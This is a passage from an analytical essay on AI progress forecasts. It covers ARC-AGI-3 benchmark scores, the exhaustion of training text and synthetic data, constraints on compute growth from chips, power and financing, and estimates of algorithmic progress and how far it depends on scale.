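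The plan only works if a model that learns inefficiently can do research. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that it can't, because research changes constantly and requires quick adaptation. The essay also asks why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field. A year later, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Evidently, a model that learns inefficiently can still do original work where a computer can check the answer. The argument about adaptation still applies to some extent to research whose results take months to judge.

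### ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

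ARC Prize now reports results on two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November adapted score comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and the two November standard scores come from Mowshowitz's posts that month.

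| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

These scores are good evidence that models can learn new rules quickly within a session. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize later revised five of its Astra metrics, so the 96% figure should be treated with some caution.

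The benchmark counts actions inside the game, which leaves out the trillions of tokens a model was trained on beforehand and any practice it had on similar puzzles. The games are also small, with fixed rules and fast feedback, and playing them doesn't change the model's parameters.

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower in the setup where it had to rely on its own notes, which supports Patel's view that written summaries lose something important. But OpenAI recovered most of the loss with better engineering, without a new theory of learning.

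### When does the text run out?

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. A commentator in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expects data to run out between 2028 and 2031. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the central estimate, so fewer than three more doublings would use up the stock.

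OpenAI's recent results show no sign so far that a shortage of text is holding pretraining back. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A shortage of text would more likely have slowed the improvement. But larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration, and the result is weaker evidence about medicine or law because code is the easiest kind of text to generate artificially.

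Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Developers can train a model on the same text up to four times and get almost the same results as with new text. They can also train it on synthetic data, which computers generate.

The LessWrong essay describes two experiments with synthetic data. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents. Training on these produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns that followed hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and this warm-up helped more than a similar one on ten times as much web text.

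Rewriting documents can draw out information they already contain, but it can't supply a fact that none of them mentions. Synthetic data is more powerful when something outside the model can check it. A program that passes its tests, for instance, is a new correct example even if a model wrote it.

### Reinforcement learning environments

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing this kind of checked data. It works only if the model occasionally succeeds. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. With a success rate of one in a billion, the developer will probably never find anything to reward.

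Experts can solve this problem by writing demonstrations that get the model started. Patel found data companies advertising very specific jobs, such as turning old files into polished Word documents and, for lawyers, writing realistic merger reviews. Other companies build environments where models can practice, including close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb.

For skills like these, the stock of existing text matters less than the cost of making new data. Developers can keep making it as long as they can pay experts and reliably score the results.

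### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the latter term a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress to data.

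Millidge's main example is Qwen 3, which performs far better than the much older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training setup. Millidge credits a larger training set that matches the skills people test. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen 3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

This was an argument from experience, and Millidge suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han did so in September 2026, using public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. That is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from models, so data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

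The test runs used about 1/30,000 of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messy data. They also note that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small tests can't show. So the study supports the direction of Millidge's claim but doesn't settle how much data matters for the most advanced models.

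### Skills that are hard to check

If most progress comes from data, models should improve fastest where data is easy to make and check, as they have in code and mathematics. Other skills leave few usable records. For example, therapists can't publish their sessions, and companies negotiate in private. Developers can pay experts for examples and scoring guides, but a model trained on these may learn only what the raters like.

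This pushed Millidge towards slightly longer timelines. Having experts cover every skill one by one reminded him of the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote out specialists' knowledge as rules. He expected the new approach to be slow and very expensive, and thought it unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his study with Han. The improvements they found came mostly from better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do that work without knowing any other field, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. He also notes that methods developed for one area have spread to many others, as the transformer did from translation.

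The study gives that conclusion only limited support, because it covers pretraining and scores models mostly on multiple-choice questions, whereas Millidge's worry is largely about the expert examples and environments used later in training. Better filtering of web pages won't produce data on negotiations that nobody recorded. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this is why people with long timelines often expect a shortage of data from outside AI research to limit progress even after AI research is automated.

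Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that progress can still accelerate even if a shortage of human data makes every step take 50% longer, because each step can still be faster than the one before. This holds if the slowdown stays at the same percentage. It may stay the same within AI research, where experiments on computers provide new data. That is less likely in fields where the data comes from watching patients, companies or students for years, because a smarter model can't speed up those observations.

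## How long can computing power keep growing?

Developers can partly make up for scarce text by using more computing power to generate synthetic data, train on the same documents several times and run reinforcement learning. Reaching transformative AI with existing methods therefore depends heavily on the supply of computing power, which has grown several-fold every year but can't keep growing that fast forever.

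### Current growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. The trend is much less certain after early 2025 because companies publish little about how they train their best models.

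The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly. Analysts count it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar estimate, in which the stock doubles about every seven months.

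Newer data suggest slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), compared with about sixfold in 2023. These figures cover new sales, but if sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales show hints of a further slowdown, which may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

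Training compute has outgrown the chip supply partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that they have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

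The leading companies have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have room to keep growing by increasing their share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

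After that, the leading companies can't increase their computing power much faster than the chip industry grows. If the illustration is roughly right, their growth will have to slow towards a factor of 2.5 or 3 a year sometime between about 2028 and 2031, unless the industry speeds up.

### Chips and memory

Late deliveries already limit some builders, and money will probably be the next constraint. The timing of limits further up the supply chain is harder to predict.

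A fabrication plant makes the processor, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the plants that can make the best processors. Other companies make the fast memory that a processor needs. A manufacturer then joins the two into a finished chip in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished chip. New fabrication plants take years to build, so output over the next couple of years depends mostly on plants that already exist or are under construction.

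The AI industry could easily afford more chip plants. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC's capital spending over five years came to about $150 billion, and Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of it. But TSMC has to be confident that demand will last before building more, because it would be left with idle plants if the boom ended.

Recent chip output suggests that the industry hasn't reached its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. These chips need fabrication, packaging and memory, so none of the three can have been a hard limit for Google that quarter. But Google may have got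 capacity that would otherwise have gone to other buyers, in which case its growth is weak evidence about the world's total.

Prices suggest that, at least for a while earlier in the year, buyers wanted more chips than the industry could supply. The cost of renting computing power normally falls by about 30% a year as chips improve. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that it had instead risen by 30% in four months.

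### Power, construction and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* similarly estimates that AI draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so demand for power grows more slowly than computing power. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year while its power capacity grew threefold. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves as fast as it did at OpenAI, demand for power will grow about 1.9-fold a year. It would rise from 22 gigawatts to roughly 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about what the whole United States uses on average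 today.

This crude projection suggests that power will be a severe constraint by the end of the decade, even if developers can find enough for the next year or two. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so some developers install their own gas turbines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year of that output would be more than twice the 22 gigawatts above.

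Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, which is fast for a project of this size. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest site now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches twice Colossus 2's computing power before Hyperion does, the next doubling will take more than ten months.

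Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted this kind of slowdown in 2025. Larger projects take longer to finish, and investors want to see what the last one earned before they pay for the next. There are signs that projects are already taking longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft still wanted more data centre capacity but cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering it.

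Local opposition has had less effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Four companies alone plan to spend more than eight times that in 2026, and a developer who loses one site can often build on another. Opposition would limit the whole industry only if it led to state or national restrictions.

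### Can the builders afford it?

Most of the recent growth in compute has come from higher spending. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on AI compute grew by a factor of more than 2.4 a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity more than tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth in capacity came from larger budgets and the rest from more computing capacity per dollar.

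Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta in 2026 comes to over $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

Free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, is the usual test of whether the company can pay for this itself. In the table, the spending plans come from Fitzgerald and the cash flows from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results.

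| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together, the four spent about $26 billion more than they took in. Epoch AI had projected that capital spending across these companies and Oracle would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, because spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, Alphabet's free cash flow would have turned negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, so both turned negative sooner than projected. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, but its free cash flow would have been negative without it.

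These companies aren't about to run out of money. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. But the companies now depend on outside investors, some of whom are getting nervous. Meta's shares fell by 7% after its results and Alphabet's by 12.6%, the largest one-day fall since Alphabet went public.

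Near-term forecasts still show growth. 王 reports that the industry expects capital spending of $1.3 trillion next year. The same article cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P Global that the six largest builders will have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and won't recover until about 2029. Much of the growth in computing power in those years will therefore depend on investors' confidence, which can disappear well before a new power station is finished.

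### Running out of GDP

A company can borrow when it runs out of cash, but the world can't invest more than it produces. Cunningham and colleagues mention that productivity may grow too slowly to support ever-larger investment in AI, so that we "run out of GDP". They take the phrase from *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, a forthcoming essay by their co-author Basil Halperin, an economist.

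The arithmetic is simple. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose the spending keeps growing by 70% a year and world output grows by 5% in dollar terms. After *t* years, AI's share of world output will be

1% × (1.70 / 1.05)^t

which is about 11% in 2031 and 29% in 2033. The world currently devotes about a quarter of its output to investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. So the current trend has to end within about seven years, and probably well before that, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

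Keeping compute growing at the pace of the leading companies would be harder still. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so quadrupling compute every year requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold annually. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half the current GDP of the United States.

Other projections put the limit at slightly different dates. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolates the growth in training costs from the models of 2023 and projects that a single model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't support the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute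 would take until about 2050.

The usual reply is that better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. There is good evidence for this so far. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, and its annualised spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. The two figures are from different months, and the spending figure leaves out staff and other costs, but they suggest that revenue can cover a large part of spending on compute.

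Todd also argues that revenue could go much higher. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten copies of a model at the level of GPT-5. If each copy could do the work of a typical American office worker, who earns about $50 an hour, the chip's output would be worth up to $500 an hour, and investors would be willing to pay for many more chips. But today's models can't do most of that work without help, and developers may need several more rounds of investment to make models that can.

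Storm argues in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that the $5 trillion of data centre investment planned between 2026 and 2030 won't pay off, because revenue will grow too slowly and running the models will cost too much. AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

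Revenue is also limited by GDP. If revenue of $45 billion grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's roughly has, it would exceed world output in under four years. So the reply is convincing for the next few years but much weaker for the 2030s. If AI can eventually earn a large part of what the world now pays in wages, its builders could afford to spend perhaps ten times as much as they do today. At current growth rates, their spending would reach that level in about five years. It could avoid the limit altogether only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster than any country's ever has.

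Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped rising. Companies that spent the same amount every year would still buy about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and would add the new chips to the ones they already had.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year. If budgets stop rising and compute grows only 1.5-fold, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Capabilities tend to improve by similar amounts each time effective compute doubles, so the sensible comparison is between logarithms:

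log 4.5 / log 13.5 ≈ 0.58

Progress continues at 58% of its earlier pace, and a gain that used to take a year takes about 21 months.

This example is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that efficiency keeps tripling. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so slower growth in computing power would also slow their research. The example also ignores any help they get from AI, which would speed up their research.

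Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes the effect on research. It has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute, E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. If experiment compute E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A settles at λ/β times that rate. When growth in experiment compute slows, algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion.

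Time horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues combined this with their model and derived a simple rule for the future:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons. These growth rates are logarithmic, so a fall in compute growth from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year leaves only 27% of the old rate. In the example above, the rule implies that efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Effective compute would roughly double each year, and progress that takes a year at the old rate would take 3.7 years instead of 21 months.

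The team checked part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so differences in time horizon should mostly reflect compute. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

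For their forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in 2025. In that scenario, growth continues at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The delays, compared with simply extending the old trend, are:

- **One-week tasks at 50% success:** two years.
- **One-month tasks at 50% success:** four years, from 2029 to 2033.
- **One-month tasks at 80% success:** seven years.

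Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown. Allowing for the slight flattening lengthens the delays, and the one-week milestone slips by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect. If their number keeps growing while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

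The most important assumption is that only computing power limits algorithmic research. This rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress with the chips they already have. Kwa and colleagues were less pessimistic about the same problem. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because companies would put more money into algorithms instead.

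The forecast's dates are already outdated because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and they have recently doubled about twice as fast. Growth in training compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the shift to reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so horizons and compute don't always grow in a fixed ratio. If the recent pace continues, AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins, and the four-year delay for that milestone will disappear.

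The slowdown could still matter a great deal for ordinary work. Jobs that take a working month are nearly ten doublings away from the 12-minute jobs in Naam's comparison. Even if each doubling takes only 3.6 months, models wouldn't reach month-long jobs until the second half of 2029, so the last doublings would fall in the years when compute growth is likely to be slowing.

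## Where do algorithmic gains come from, and do they need scale?

If computing power grows more slowly towards the end of the decade, more of the progress will have to come from better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that researchers need more chips to find those methods. A separate worry is that many of the methods may only help in ever larger training runs. In that case, a developer with excellent researchers and a fixed number of chips could still stop making progress.

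### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much a model should have improved from extra training compute alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that doesn't come from extra workers and machines.

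Suppose that with 2024 methods, a score of 130 on some index takes 10^24 operations and a score of 140 takes 10^25. In 2025, a developer reaches 140 with 2 × 10^24. The old methods would have needed 10^25, so the efficiency gain is

10^25 / (2 × 10^24) = 5

Training compute doubled and efficiency rose fivefold, so effective compute rose tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 70% of the improvement.

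Because the gain from methods is calculated as a remainder, any error in the other measurements changes it. If the developer had secretly used only 10^24 operations, the true gain would be tenfold. If the model had practised on questions like those in the test, the true gain would be less than fivefold. "Methods" here also includes better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of pretraining gains in their small test runs.

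### Three times a year, or sixty?

Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so compute efficiency roughly tripled each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to overall progress than better methods did.

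| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to halve the compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | about 3× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scores from many benchmarks | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including reinforcement learning | about 10× | 3.6 months |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | The cheapest model yet to reach each level | about 60× | 2 months |

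Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold and a tenfold annual gain to 1,000-fold, so forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used.

The first three estimates differ because they measure different things, not because they come from rival groups. Anson Ho worked on all three. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, while benchmark scores reflect some of it. The tenfold figure is Ho's personal best guess for the whole training process, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho joked that it might change from day to day.

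The 60-fold figure, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell, including levels that an earlier model might already have reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. The 60-fold rate is therefore useful for judging how soon smaller companies will be able to match today's best models, but it's a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

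The data behind all these estimates are poor, partly because companies rarely disclose training compute. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption is wrong, and that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices found about threefold. These estimates may not measure the same thing, since they come from training loss, an executive's guess and prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence supports an estimate of several times a year, but not a much more precise one.

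Even a tenfold gain per year is surprisingly fast. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out at the end of 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs have a lot in common. Ho thinks better data explains part of the discrepancy. The rest may come from inventions that help more as training runs grow.

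### Testing the inventions one by one

Some algorithmic improvements save the same share of compute in every training run. Others are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save a larger share in larger runs. As an illustration, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a new algorithm that cuts compute by a factor of 2 in a run of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10^25. Epoch AI's earlier *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorted algorithms into these two groups, partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models.

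Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested:

- activation functions, the simple curves that shape each artificial neuron's output
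- positional encodings, which tell the network the order of the words
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range
- learning-rate schedules, which set how large the training steps are at each stage
- optimizers, the rules for turning errors into changes in the parameters

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two each. The team also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for inventions the team didn't test, such as better datasets, still left the total below a factor of 100.

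The team then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformers improved faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017 training runs raised the gap to about 77 times. By contrast, transformers with and without the inventions made after 2017 improved at nearly the same rate, so those inventions helped about equally at every size tested.

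The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided their compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this split, but the Chinchilla study later found that it gave too little to data. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

For a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains:

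| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Dividing compute by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times this total, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference. At only 10^16 operations, the gain over ten years may have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

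### How far to trust the result

Cunningham and colleagues write that this work shows "conclusively" that the usual model of algorithmic progress is wrong. Ho is more cautious, with good reason. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold figure comes from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a slope becomes a large one. Hardly anyone has worked on training very large LSTMs, and better tuning might also have narrowed the gap.

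The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The gap widened within the range the team tested, and an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs.

The experiments also reveal a problem with the yearly rates, which depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a case where developers invent nothing new and only build larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, which fall further behind as compute grows, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

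So some of the "algorithmic progress" in historical estimates may come from growth in compute. The 63% figure is based on compute growing 4.1-fold a year, which implies that each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the measured advantage over LSTMs, even if no one develops a new algorithm.

### Why better algorithms could stall

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what is at stake. In the usual one, capability is simply effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

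capability = A × T

Doubling A is then always as good as doubling T. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, the training run is too small to make use of further improvements.

| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
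| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Algorithms improve twofold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve another tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute doubles | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability can't exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. When compute doubles, capability quadruples, because the larger run can use ideas researchers had already found.

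Only the compute changed between the third and fourth rows, but an outsider could easily conclude that algorithms had become twice as good, because dividing capability by compute gives 100 in the third row and 200 in the fourth. A forecaster who projected this apparent algorithmic progress into a period of constant compute would expect gains that would not occur.

Real algorithmic gains depend on scale much less than the formula implies. In the formula, once algorithms are ahead of compute, a tenfold increase in compute raises measured efficiency tenfold. For transformers compared with LSTMs, the same increase only slightly more than doubles measured efficiency. Transformers also beat LSTMs at a fixed size. The evidence therefore suggests that algorithmic progress would slow, but not stop, if compute stopped growing.

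Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why a halt might never come. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company stuck with the same chips for years would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

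### How large is the correction?

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, automated AI research may be less likely to keep accelerating without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year before, rather than with a design from 2012.

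Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is about three-quarters of the measured gain.

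This is a better way to ask the question, since comparing a model with an LSTM doesn't tell a company what its researchers achieved last year. But the three-quarters figure comes from made-up numbers, and Davidson is guessing how companies measure this.

Some evidence points to progress at a fixed scale. Patel and Han found gains from data and models that multiply to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or nearly twofold a year, all at 10^19 operations. Gundlach and colleagues found slower gains in small runs, probably because they didn't test datasets. Progress may still depend on large runs, since large models may have helped to filter or write some of the newer data.

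### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence from much larger models on 4 December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning.

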